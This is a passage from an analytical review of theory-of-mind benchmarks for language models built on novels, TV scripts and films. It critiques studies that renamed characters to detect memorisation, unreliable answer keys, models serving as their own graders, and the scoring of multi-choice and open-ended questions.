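| SummScreen: summarise television dialogue | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| CSI: mark the words that refer to the culprit | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| PersoNet: choose the trait that a passage from a novel shows | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

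The scores for TVShowGuess, FriendsQA and PersoNet are percentages of correct answers. MovieCoref and CSI use F1, which combines the share of the right words that a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. The score for the summaries measures how much wording they share with a human summary. Because these measures differ, a ten-point drop doesn't mean the same thing in every row.

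All eighteen scores fell, and those for speaker guessing fell most. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that models rely on memory to identify speakers and culprits, and rely more on reasoning to understand personality. GPT-4o fits this pattern, losing 46.2 points on TVShowGuess and only 4.0 on personality. Llama fits it less well, because it lost more on personality (16.0 points) than on finding the culprit (13.6).

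The personality results are also less precise than they look. Every PersoNet score in the study is an even whole number, so the test probably had 50 questions. GPT-4o's drop from 56% to 52% would then amount to two questions, and Llama's 16-point drop to eight. Neither drop is a good basis for judging how much personality questions depend on memory.

### Telling a model not to remember

Jiang and Ferraro also used prompts to try to influence how the models answered, without changing the names. They borrowed a distinction from psychology between verbatim memory, which keeps exact wording, and gist memory, which keeps the essential meaning. In the "verbatim" prompt, they told the model to recall the speakers' names directly, without reasoning or using context. In the "gist" prompt, they told it to match relationships, important events and personality traits to known characters, without recalling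 who said each line.

On TVShowGuess with the real names, GPT-4o scored 78.2% with ordinary instructions, about 77.5% with the verbatim prompt, and about 70% with the gist prompt. The other two models also scored lowest with the gist prompt. Rewording the prompts changed the scores by less than a point.

The verbatim prompt may have made no difference because the models were already answering from memory, as Jiang and Ferraro argue, or because they ignored the instruction. The drop with the gist prompt is also ambiguous. An instruction not to use memory can't erase a model's association between a line and Sheldon, and may only make the model reject a correct answer. The scores show that prompting affected the answers, but not whether the models reasoned in the way the prompts described.

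When Jiang and Ferraro combined new names with the gist prompt, fifteen of the eighteen scores were lower than with new names alone, one was unchanged and two were higher. These results mostly contradict their report that scores partly recover with the combination.

### What else the new names took away

Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drop in speaker-guessing performance to the loss of memorised wording. But they did not supply the earlier scenes, so changing the names also removed information that the task requires. To solve the comic book store scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, for example, a reader has to know about Leonard's earlier conversation. Even a devoted viewer could not use that knowledge if the options were Jie and Xiaoling, with no indication of which one is Leonard.

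The scores with new names are also close to chance. The three models scored between 29.7% and 32.0%, while random guessing scored 36.6% on the test set when Sang and colleagues introduced TVShowGuess. The models had been as much as 17 points apart with the real names, so their scores probably converged because they had all fallen to around chance. The exact chance level is unclear because it depends on how many names Jiang and Ferraro offered, but it would be 25% with four options, the number in their human study. Either way, it is hard to accept their view that new names and the gist prompt together reveal a model's true reasoning ability, because scores near chance reveal very little about that ability.

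Missing background can't explain the whole drop, though. Suppose that a share *s* of the speakers can be identified from the scene alone, and that a careful reader without any background gets all of these right and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*. The reader's expected score is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

Sang and colleagues judged that 53.6% of the cases from *Friends* and 32.5% of those from *The Big Bang Theory* required no earlier scenes. A reader who got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score about 68% on *Friends* and 58% on *The Big Bang Theory*, given chance levels of 31.6% and 37.8%. These estimates may be too high, since the annotators knew the characters and may have used that knowledge without noticing. Still, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, so far below both estimates that the model must also have missed many clues within the scenes.

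Some of the new names may have misled the model. *Memorization Over Reasoning?* states that the new names for the six benchmarks switched the characters' genders. The final version states that the new names kept the characters' genders, but it prints the same list for *Friends*, in which Monica becomes Bojing and Joey becomes Cuixia. An appendix labels this list as gender-switched, and GPT-4's description of Bojing calls Monica "he". GPT-4o's scores on MovieCoref and CSI are also identical in the two versions, so at least some of the final results probably come from tests with gender-switched names.

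A name of the wrong gender gives the model a false clue. If another character calls P0 "she", a model that treats Bojing as a man's name will rule out Bojing, the correct answer. In the first version, GPT-4o scored 52.1% at guessing the speaker with the real names, 35.5% with Chinese names of the right gender and 20.2% with Chinese names of the wrong gender. With English names, the last two scores were 34.2% and 15.5%. Switching the gender lowered GPT-4o's score by 15.3 points with Chinese names and 18.7 points with English names, about as much as changing the names had.

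The size of the drop also changed between versions, and neither version explains why. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o's score on TVShowGuess fell 14.6 points, from 44.8% with the real names to 30.2% with new ones. In the final version, its score was nearly the same with new names but 33 points higher with the real ones. The conclusion that recall accounts for most of GPT-4o's success depends heavily on the final version's results.

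### Descriptions and human checks

Jiang and Ferraro tried to restore some of the missing information for speaker guessing by adding short character descriptions, written by GPT-4, to the prompt. The scores hardly changed, which they take to mean that descriptions have little influence on the models' decisions.

The descriptions may have given the wrong kind of information. They describe Joey as "energetic, extroverted, and casual" and Ross as insecure and in emotional turmoil, but they don't mention that Monica is Ross's sister, or anything that has happened to the characters apart from this turmoil. The annotators of TVShowGuess had needed memories of earlier events and facts such as relationships far more often than personality to identify the *Friends* characters.

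A small human study offers better evidence that people can still solve the altered scenes. Three graduate students answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the original names, then the same questions with new names.

| Participant | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| First, had never seen the series | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Second, had never seen the series | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Third, knew the series | 86.6% | 84.4% |

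None of the scores changed by more than 2.7 points, and nobody marked a question as impossible to answer with the new names. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that any drop in the models' scores must come from reliance on memorised wording.

But all three participants saw the original names first. The third had just worked out which lines were Monica's and could use this to identify Bojing, whereas the models were given only the renamed scene. The participants may also have remembered their earlier answers. The name Bojing can presumably mislead GPT-4o, but not a student who doesn't know whether it is a man's or a woman's name. Showing half of the participants only the new names would have been a fairer test.

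The participants also judged whether the new names had changed the correct answer or made it ambiguous, and found no problems in 300 judgments. Because they could see the official answer, their judgments confirm that it remained acceptable but don't show that someone could have found it from the scene.

With the original names, the participant who knew the series scored 26 to 40 points more than the two who didn't. GPT-4o gained 46 points from the real names on TVShowGuess. A large advantage from knowing a series is therefore normal, and it doesn't require remembering the script. With the new names, the two participants who didn't know the series scored 47% and 58%, while GPT-4o scored 32%. If their questions were typical of the benchmark, GPT-4o used the information in the scenes poorly, even compared with readers who had no background.

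The models could still name the source of 24% to 40% of the passages after the characters were given Chinese names, so the change doesn't block recall completely. A model that recognises *Friends* may remember that the third speaker is Ross and then use his recent divorce to work out which new name is his. Changing the names therefore keeps models from using some knowledge that a reader is supposed to have, but doesn't remove all the knowledge that Jiang and Ferraro wanted to exclude.

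### Combining new names with background

Running the same benchmark four times, with real or new names and with or without the earlier scenes, would separate these effects much better because the model can use different information in each run.

| | Real names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Without earlier scenes | Recall, clues in the scene | Clues in the scene |
| With earlier scenes | Recall, earlier scenes, clues in the scene | Earlier scenes, clues in the scene |

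The difference between the two runs without earlier scenes shows how much the model gains from what it already knows. The difference between the two runs with new names shows how much it learns about the characters by reading, which is more relevant to theory of mind.

Jiang and Ferraro report only the runs without earlier scenes, in which GPT-4o scored 78.2% and 32.0%. Yu and colleagues report 69.2% for real names without earlier scenes and about 68% for new names with them. When GPT-4 had example scenes in both cases, it did clearly better with real names. Their results don't include a run with new names and no earlier scenes, so nobody can tell how much of the 68% came from reading the earlier scenes.

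New names with background are easy to produce, because a program can make the changes and the original answers remain valid, but their quality varies. In the list that Jiang and Ferraro used for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, "Dantès", "The Count", "Monte Cristo" and "Abbé Busoni" each have a different Chinese name, although they are all the same man in the novel. A reader of the altered text would take him for four people, which could make questions about his motives impossible to answer.

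Changing more than the names may do little to stop a model from recognising the text. In the first version of their study, Jiang and Ferraro replaced distinctive places and expressions as well as names. GPT-4o still identified the source of 72% of the passages, compared with 74% when they changed only the names. The plot and dialogue remain recognisable, and rewriting those would leave little of the original work to ask about.

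### New and unpublished stories

A model can't have read an unpublished story, or any reviews or study guides about it, so testers don't need to change the names or plot. Using an unpublished story also makes the comparison with people fairer, since nobody taking the test already knows how it ends.

Jiang and Ferraro regard new or obscure texts as a costly alternative whose quality is hard to control. CharToM-QA and ROLETHINK draw their answers from e-book comments and study guides, but an unpublished story has neither. Researchers who use one would have to pay a writer, recruit readers to supply the answers, and settle disagreements about the characters. They would also have to keep the story private, which would prevent others from checking the questions.

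Using obscure published books reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it. GPT-4 scored only 2% or 3% on name-cloze tests for most modern fiction in 2023, which suggests that it had learned little about those books. But a low score doesn't prove that a book was absent from the training data, and newer models may have learned more. Stories posted online, like those that Yang and colleagues used, carry a similar risk. Condensing them changes the wording but may leave the plot recognisable.

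Chang and colleagues instead favour models whose developers disclose the training data, so that researchers can search it for a novel before using the book in a test. This would identify contaminated items, but it would not make famous books less familiar or help with the closed models many researchers want to test.

Books published after a model's training data ends are easier to obtain than unpublished ones. Michel and colleagues used one such book, *Dark Corners*, to test Llama 3 on quotation attribution. But a model trained a year later may have been trained on the book and its reviews, so its score is no longer comparable with the older model's. To measure progress, researchers have to keep adding new books, and then a higher score may only mean that the new books are easier.

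A new episode of a long-running series would test speaker guessing better than a new story. The training data of a model built before the broadcast could cover the characters as well as a regular viewer knows them, but it could not include the new lines. The model would still have the background knowledge that Jiang and Ferraro removed by changing the names, and it could succeed only by applying that knowledge to an unfamiliar scene.

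## Answer keys, question formats and automatic graders

The script of a new episode would show who says each line, but not why they say it. So for questions about motives, the answer key (the answers a benchmark counts as correct) is only as reliable as the readers or language models that produced it.

### When readers disagree with the key

Zhou and colleagues wrote the questions in CharToM-QA from readers' notes on twenty novels. They first checked 100 notes from four of the novels. Two annotators who knew the books judged whether each note described the character's mind appropriately. They called 80% of the notes accurate, 7% inappropriate and 13% open to interpretation, meaning that another reader might disagree but nothing in the book proved the note wrong. Zhou and colleagues count this last group as accurate too, for a total of 93%.

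Accepting an interpretation because nobody can refute it is a fair way to judge a comment in the margin of a novel. But the correct answer to a multiple-choice question must also be better than the other three options, and one of those may be impossible to refute too.

Doubtful notes alone can't explain why people who had read the novels scored only 62%. Suppose an ideal reader gets every question right if it comes from an accurate note, half of those from disputable notes, and a quarter of those from inappropriate notes, which is the chance level. That reader would score

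0.80 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.25 ≈ 0.88

The real readers scored 26 points lower. They may have found the questions hard, especially if they had read the books years before. The answer key may also be worse than the notes it came from, which annotators shortened and GPT-4o reworded.

The question about Vautrin's wine has a faulty key, and a reader who remembers that he drugged the wine may do worse on it than one who has forgotten. The item about Villefort from *The Count of Monte Cristo* has a different weakness, in that someone who knows the novel very well could still hesitate between two of the options. According to the key, Villefort must be suspicious of the Count and will inquire about him everywhere, while in one distractor he is wary and will carefully observe the Count's movements. GPT-4o's written answer, that Villefort would "monitor and investigate" the Count, combines the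 two and received full marks.

Data on how far readers agree with one another would show how much of the missing 38% is due to the key. Zhou and colleagues gave each question to only one person who had read the book, so they have none. If five such readers had answered each question independently, their choices would have been informative even where most of them disagreed with the key. In this illustration, the key is option 3:

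| Choices of five readers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | The question is sound |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | The key is wrong |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | Two options are defensible |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | The question is very hard, or no option is good |

Researchers could interpret the last pattern by letting the readers consult the novel and answer again. If the readers then agreed on option 3, the question was hard but fair. If they still disagreed, the question would be a poor measure of anyone's theory of mind.

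### One model in several roles

GPT-4o reworded the notes for CharToM-QA, wrote the questions and distractors, split the reference answers into points, marked the written answers, and also took the test. Some of these roles could have raised its score. A model may rate its own phrasing as natural, and may judge plausibility the same way when it answers a question as when it wrote the options.

The distractors could have had the opposite effect, because some of them draw on mistakes in models' written answers. For example, GPT-4o's answer about Vautrin mentioned "friendliness and generosity", and one of the distractors is that he wants to display his generosity. A model is more likely than a person to choose an option based on a model's mistake. The human readers took only the multiple-choice version, because Zhou and colleagues thought it nearly infeasible to have them write all the answers.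 Part of the readers' lead over the models may therefore come from the way the wrong options were made. Repeating the comparison with distractors based on people's mistakes would show how large that part is.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marking of the written answers with that of human experts. The experts scored models' answers to the questions from the human study on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 1 (perfect). Their scores had a correlation of 0.92 with bonus point coverage, 0.81 with BERTScore (a program that compares the meaning of two texts) and 0.72 with ROUGE-L (which looks for the same words in the same order).

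GPT-4o seems to rank answers much as experts do, and more closely than the older measures. But a grader's scores can correlate perfectly with the experts' and still be too strict, for instance if it gives every answer 0.2 less than they do. If the experts worked from the same reference answers as GPT-4o, any errors in the key would also have affected both.

The 0.92 applies only to coverage. Zhou and colleagues report no such check for the penalty rate, although the marker flagged defects in more than half of GPT-4o's own English answers. Its comment on the answer about Vautrin suggests that a check was needed. The marker's objection was that Vautrin more likely wanted to stay in control and conceal his true intentions, but the answer already said that he was concealing them. In the *Monte Cristo* item, one of the points the marker had to look for calls the Count "Christophe", the name of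 a servant in *Father Goriot*.

GPT-4o graded its own answers, but that alone does not explain why it came first, since it also led on multiple choice, which needs no grader, and on ROUGE-L. The order of the other models is less certain. Qwen2-7B was second of the six on coverage and last on ROUGE-L, although Zhou and colleagues say that the different measures rank the models similarly.

### Having people check a model's questions

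Other researchers have models write the key as well and ask people only to check it. Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LF-VideoQA* to produce 6,327 questions about 94 recent films. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, reads the screenplay scene by scene and records what each character sees, hears and concludes. Another, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a question and a list of claims that a good answer should make, then checks each claim against the screenplay.

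One question is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by a late scene in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world but later admits he isn't sure, and Logan finally sees the agency decline to do it. The claims concern what characters have seen and been told, so they should leave less room for interpretation than Vautrin's motives do.

A different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decides whether an answer states, contradicts or omits each claim. Some claims are "core", which a complete answer must include, and others are background that it may leave out but must not contradict. This gives two scores:

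Recall = core claims stated ÷ all core claims

Precision = claims stated ÷ (claims stated + claims contradicted)

An answer therefore loses no marks for an interpretation that the key doesn't mention, as long as it contradicts none of the claims. CharToM-QA's marker is stricter because it looks for any factual or logical error.

Two annotators independently checked 150 of the questions. Both wanted to keep 83.3% of them and 85.3% of the reference answers. They also examined 494 claims. Although the claims are mostly about events in a screenplay, both annotators considered only 80.4% of them factually supported.

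The two agreed 81% to 97% of the time, depending on what they were judging, but much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each approved 91% of the questions at random would agree on about 84% of them. Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was limited once they adjusted for chance. The check suggests that most of the questions are acceptable, but it can't reliably identify the bad ones.

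The annotators also saw the official answers, and people readily accept a plausible answer they would not have given themselves. A stricter check would have the annotators answer each question before seeing the official answer.

### How MovieGraph-ToM makes its questions

In *MovieGraph-ToM*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) used models to write questions on a much larger scale, producing about 65,000 on feature films. They took screenplays and keyframes (still images from the films) from MovieNet, an existing collection. A program used the subtitles' timestamps to match each part of the script to the images from the same moment.

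Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted a graph for each film. Its points are characters, objects, places and events. Its links are either mental states or causes, and each link comes with evidence from the script or the images. Suppose that in one film a housekeeper called Ruth burns a letter to her employer. The graph might contain these two links:

(Ruth, believes, the letter will ruin her employer, her remark to the cook)

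(the letter arrives, causes, Ruth burns it, the scene at the stove)

At least two other models checked every proposed link. Their verdict was final if they agreed; otherwise, the decision went to a human expert or to another model that the researchers had trained on experts' decisions. This process kept only 46.9% of the 103,232 mental states and 25.5% of the 8,936 causes that Gemini had proposed. The checking was evidently necessary, but no person would have reviewed a mistake that the checking models shared.

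The questions form trees, in which each answer determines the next question. The first might be why Ruth burned the letter. If the model answers that she wanted to protect her employer, the next question might be what she thought the letter would reveal. If it answers that she was jealous, it might have to say of whom. Wrong answers have follow-up questions too. Once the model reaches the end of a path, it also has to answer the questions on the branches it didn't take. Each of these starts with a supposition, such as "Assume that Ruth burned the letter out of jealousy."

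The model receives only the relevant part of the script and up to five keyframes, not the graph or the film itself. Wei and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of long-range reasoning, but whoever selects the excerpt has already found the relevant scenes. Shaar and colleagues point out the same limitation.

The description of the dataset is also inconsistent. Wei and colleagues say it covers 30 films, and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey, repeats this number. But they also report 103,232 proposed mental states, an average of 2,647 per film, which implies 39 films. The averages for causes and plot points imply 39 as well. The percentages for the three question formats add up to about 106%, as do those for the three levels of the trees. Although the dataset's name refers to theory of mind, only 1.8% of the questions are classified as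 reasoning about beliefs. The largest groups are about behaviour prediction (22.8%), emotions (19.3%) and intentions (15.8%).

### Choosing one answer or several

Wei and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Single-choice | Multi-choice | Open-ended (average score) | Suppositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 70.8% | 0.674 | 0.918 |
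| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 66.9% | 0.675 | 0.893 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.6% | 61.5% | 0.662 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.8% | 35.4% | 0.664 | 0.875 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 84.6% | 26.9% | 0.622 | 0.828 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, 92.0%, and led in all five categories that Wei and colleagues compare. They attribute this to the model's scale, design and training data. But Gemini also drafted the graphs on which the questions were based, so it may have had the same advantage as GPT-4o on CharToM-QA.

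All ten models did much worse on multi-choice questions than on single-choice ones. Wei and colleagues call this the "multiple-choice pitfall" and conclude that well-written distractors easily mislead models. But single-choice questions also have distractors, and the researchers never say how the two formats differ.

In this contrast, "multi-choice" usually means that several options may be right and the model has to select all of them. Such questions are harder even for someone who understands the film equally well in both formats. If a model judges each of four options correctly 92% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of the time, which is about Gemini's score. Random guessing would score only about 7%, because there are fifteen ways to select at least one of four options. But Wei and colleagues describe LLaVA's 26.9% as close to chance,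 which would fit four options with one right answer. If so, it is unclear what made these questions different.

The dataset has about 10,400 multi-choice questions, but the scores probably come from a small part of it. For nine of the ten models, the multi-choice score corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 130. With 130 questions, the margin of error for Gemini's 70.8% is about 8 points. The drop from single-choice questions is too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 could be.

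### Explaining an answer

In open-ended questions, which make up about half of the dataset, the model has to write an explanation. The score for each answer combines the verdict of a judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with ROUGE-L:

Score = 0.7 × judge's score + 0.3 × ROUGE-L

An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 0.7. No model's average score reached 0.7, and Wei and colleagues conclude that models can often choose the right answer without being able to explain it.

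The formula may account for most of this gap. Good answers rarely share much wording with a reference answer. On CharToM-QA, GPT-4o's average ROUGE-L score was 0.215, and the other models scored lower. If ROUGE-L is 0.2, an explanation that the judge rates as perfect gets only 0.76 overall, and one rated 0.9 gets 0.69 and fails. Gemini's average of 0.674 would then correspond to an average of about 0.88 from the judge, which doesn't suggest that it failed to explain its answers.

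Comparing an average score with the percentage of questions a model gets right is also misleading, because most answers can pass even when the average is just below the pass mark. Gemini could hardly have reached 92.0% overall if most of its open-ended answers had failed, unless the test contained far fewer open-ended questions than the dataset does.

Wei and colleagues found further evidence of weak explanations in the deeper levels of the trees. Gemini's accuracy rose from 90.1% on the first level to 93.3% on the third, while its average score fell from 0.892 to 0.760. They suggest that models reach the right answer without working through the steps. But if the third level contains more open-ended questions, the word-overlap rule would lower its average even with equally good explanations. Separate scores for each format at each level would show whether question format caused the drop.

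All ten models did best on the third level, and LLaVA's accuracy rose from 50.2% on the first level to 84.5% on the third. This rise is surprising if deeper questions require longer chains of reasoning. The follow-up questions may give away information about earlier ones. For example, a model could learn that Ruth was afraid of the letter from a question about what she feared it would reveal.

### Reasoning from a supposition

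The models scored between 0.828 and 0.918 on the branches introduced by a supposition. Wei and colleagues call this promising and take it as a sign that models can reason logically without depending on memorised facts.

The scores are weak evidence of a separate capacity. For seven of the ten models, they are within 1.5 points of the model's overall accuracy, so they may reflect only how well it answers questions of this kind. Some of the suppositions are also false in the film, which makes the answer key harder to justify. If Ruth was never jealous, for example, no scene can show whom she was jealous of, so the correct answer is whatever the question writer found most plausible. A model may do well because its plausibility judgments match the writer's.

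### Unsolvable items and small human samples

Unsolvable items lower everybody's score, but they don't usually exaggerate the gap between people and models. Suppose that a share *u* of the items can't be solved and that people and models guess equally well on those. If people get a share *h* of the other items right and models get *m*, the gap in the published scores is

(1 − *u*) × (*h* − *m*)

Unsolvable questions shrink the measured gap between people and models if both score equally on them. If 20% of the questions were unsolvable, a 20-point gap on the solvable questions would shrink to 16 points overall. In CharToM-QA, people who had read the novels scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o when both saw the longer passage. If a quarter of those questions were unsolvable, the gap on the rest would be nearly 27 points.

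A wrong key distorts scores more than an unsolvable item because it penalises understanding. Someone who guesses among four options will still match the key a quarter of the time, while someone who knows the right answer and finds it among the other options never will. Wrong keys can therefore hide or even reverse a human lead. Distractors based on models' mistakes can exaggerate a human lead, as can choosing items that a model has already failed, which is how PersonaEval selected the questions for its human participants.

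Unsolvable items can help detect memorisation. In the *South Park* scene from ToM-in-AMC, nothing shows whether Kyle or Stan asks what a dying giraffe sounds like. A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so one that consistently named the right boy in many scenes like this would probably be remembering the script.

Small human samples make the gap between human and model scores less certain, but they don't bias it in a known direction. For ToM-in-AMC, Yu and colleagues gave 166 scenes to one rater and 169 to the other, apparently with no overlap. One rater identified 87.2% of the speakers and the other 89.7%.

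The large number of speakers makes the average look precise, with a margin of error of under 3 points. But that margin describes how these two people would do on more scenes, not how other people would do. For an average based on only two people, the 95% margin is

12.7 × (difference between their scores ÷ 2)

which comes to about 15 points here. This is only a rough guide, because the two read different scenes. GPT-4's best score was about 20 points below theirs, so the gap probably holds for people in general, though its size is very uncertain.

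The human scores for single films are even less reliable. On *Last Tango in Paris*, where GPT-4 did better than the raters, one rater got all 11 speakers right and the other got 10 of 14. The second rater may have been less attentive or had harder scenes. The two made 66 errors across all eleven films. If both had read every scene, Yu and colleagues could have seen which speakers neither rater could identify.

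## Whether a correct answer shows theory of mind

Suppose a model reads a scene in which a landlady flatters one of her lodgers, and correctly answers that she hopes to borrow money from him. Anyone who concludes that the model has theory of mind is relying on three premises:

1. The question requires reasoning about mental states.
2. The model answered it by reasoning about mental states.
3. The model can do the same in other settings.

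A correct answer about a character's motive shows theory of mind only if the model inferred the motive itself and can also recognize what real people think and feel. For example, a model might be asked why a landlady flatters someone. If the narrator has just said that she borrows from everyone she flatters, the model only has to repeat that. If the scene has no such clue, the model may still have learned the answer from a study guide. And a model that does work out her motive may fail to notice that the person typing to it is upset.

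### Does the question require theory of mind?

A model can answer many questions correctly without theory of mind. It can name a speaker because somebody has just addressed him as Tom, or explain a famous scene because it has memorised an explanation. It can also rely on ordinary expectations about the world. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example in which Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because people keep forks there.

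Better test design can block a shortcut like this. If Anne leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, a model that thinks about Anne will answer "bedroom" and a model that thinks about forks will answer "kitchen". The value of a correct answer as evidence is the ratio

P(correct | the model reasons about minds) ÷ P(correct | the model uses the shortcut)

If a model using either method gives that method's answer 95% of the time, the ratio for the original story is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so a correct answer is no evidence of which method the model used. For the reversed story, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19.

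However, the tester has to think of the shortcut first. One that is easy to overlook is treating every story as a false-belief test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints 2025 results on a reworded version of ToMi, whose true-belief questions are about characters who know where the object is.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
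|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

OpenAI's o3-mini did almost perfectly on the false-belief questions and GPT-4o did very poorly, but their averages across false-belief and true-belief questions were less than five points apart. This is probably because o3-mini often assumed a character had missed something, whether or not that was so. At low reasoning effort, it scored 62.5% and 65.5% on the two kinds of question, so longer reasoning mostly moved its mistakes from false-belief to true-belief questions. The full o1 model improved on true-belief questions with more effort, from 37.0% to 49.0%.

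### Did the model use it?

Even a perfect question can't show how a model reached its answer. Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute about language models comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Write *A* for what somebody does, *M* for the mental state that a person infers from it, and *f* for the mental process that leads from one to the other:

*f*(*A*) = *M* for a person, and *f*′(*A*) = *M*′ for a model

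Some researchers ask whether a language model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches those answers in the same way. According to Hu and colleagues, most findings in favor of theory of mind in models concern the answers and most findings against it concern the process, so both sets of findings can be right.

They prefer to ask about the process, and use the mirror test to explain why. An animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and touches its forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but nobody would conclude the test is worthless for animals.

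In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that if language models pass the standard tests, researchers must either accept that the models have theory of mind or give up the tests. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied that researchers need not do either, because people judge whether something has a mind partly by what they know about how its behaviour is produced. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but a recording of the same words needs no reply.

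There are good reasons not to require a model to reach its answer the way a person would. De Haan and colleagues are interested only in what a model does, so they don't distinguish between having a skill and acting as if one had it. Psychologists also haven't settled how people work out what others think and feel. People may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go directly from a visible cue to a feeling. If people sometimes go directly from cue to feeling, a model that infers excitement from trembling in the same way doesn't obviously lack theory of mind.

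How a model reaches an answer still matters for predicting how it will answer other questions. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table and someone who can multiply give the same answer to 3 × 7, but only the second can work out 213 × 261. The comparable test for a model is a story that differs from those it has seen in a way that should change the answer.

### Small changes to familiar stories

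Ullman tried this on GPT-3.5 in early 2023. In the original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct continuation, which was that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In another story, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 answered correctly here too.

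Ullman then changed the stories so that the characters would know the truth, or at least have no reason to hold the original characters' belief. GPT-3.5 usually gave the same answer as before. For their 2026 study, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same kinds of change, in case newer models had learned Ullman's. For each kind of change, the table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong belief on Ullman's stories and the newer models' average scores on two questions.

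| Change | GPT-3.5, wrong belief | Claude without reasoning | Claude with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 95% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The character can't read | 98% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
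| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Somebody tells the character about the move | 97% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to changes unrelated to the story. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag version, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer, but it favoured chocolate when the prompt accidentally had a second space before one of the sentences.

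Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions from the multiplication table and then fails on 213 × 261, its 99% score doesn't show that it has almost learned to multiply.

By that standard, the newer results are an improvement. Claude with reasoning got full marks on five of the seven kinds of change and did better than the same model without reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model find an answer it could already reach, rather than giving it new abilities. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "Nike shoes" and reads the label. Claude without reasoning first said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why.

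Their evidence for this explanation is limited. Besides these fourteen questions, they cite a test of memory and nested beliefs, on which Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without, and benchmark results from 2025 in which reasoning models generally did better than others. But a new ability could explain higher scores as well as steadier use of an old one could, and switching off Claude's reasoning does not restore the model as it was before it learned to reason. The new stories also follow a recipe that has been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may train a model on the items it failed, which could teach it those answers without teaching it the general skill. New wording doesn't rule this out if a model has learned the recipe.

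The two remaining failures both involve objects in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see where it is. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

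Another explanation is that nobody had told the model what Adu could see. Ullman's story about the transparent bag includes the words "so you can see what is inside", but readers of his story about transparent containers have to infer this. The new stories may differ in the same way. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that earlier models often failed because they didn't make this common-sense inference. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stating such inferences explicitly removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

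It is debatable whether such an error is a failure of theory of mind. If a model doesn't know that people can see through glass, the error comes from missing knowledge about glass. If it knows this but doesn't apply it to Adu, it has failed to judge what Adu knows, which is what the test is meant to measure. Hu and colleagues also point out that people do worse on altered stories than on the originals, though not as badly as the models in the same study, so some of the difficulty comes from the extra detail.

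### One model on five tests

If a model has a general ability to reason about minds, it should do reasonably well on many different tests. Yang and colleagues list GPT-5.4's scores on several benchmarks. To compare tests with different chance levels, one can calculate how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the model covers:

(score − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

| Test | Material | Chance level | GPT-5.4 | Adjusted |
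|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Template stories, about 40 words | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| SimpleToM | Everyday stories, about 38 words | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| FANToM | Conversations, about 540 words | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
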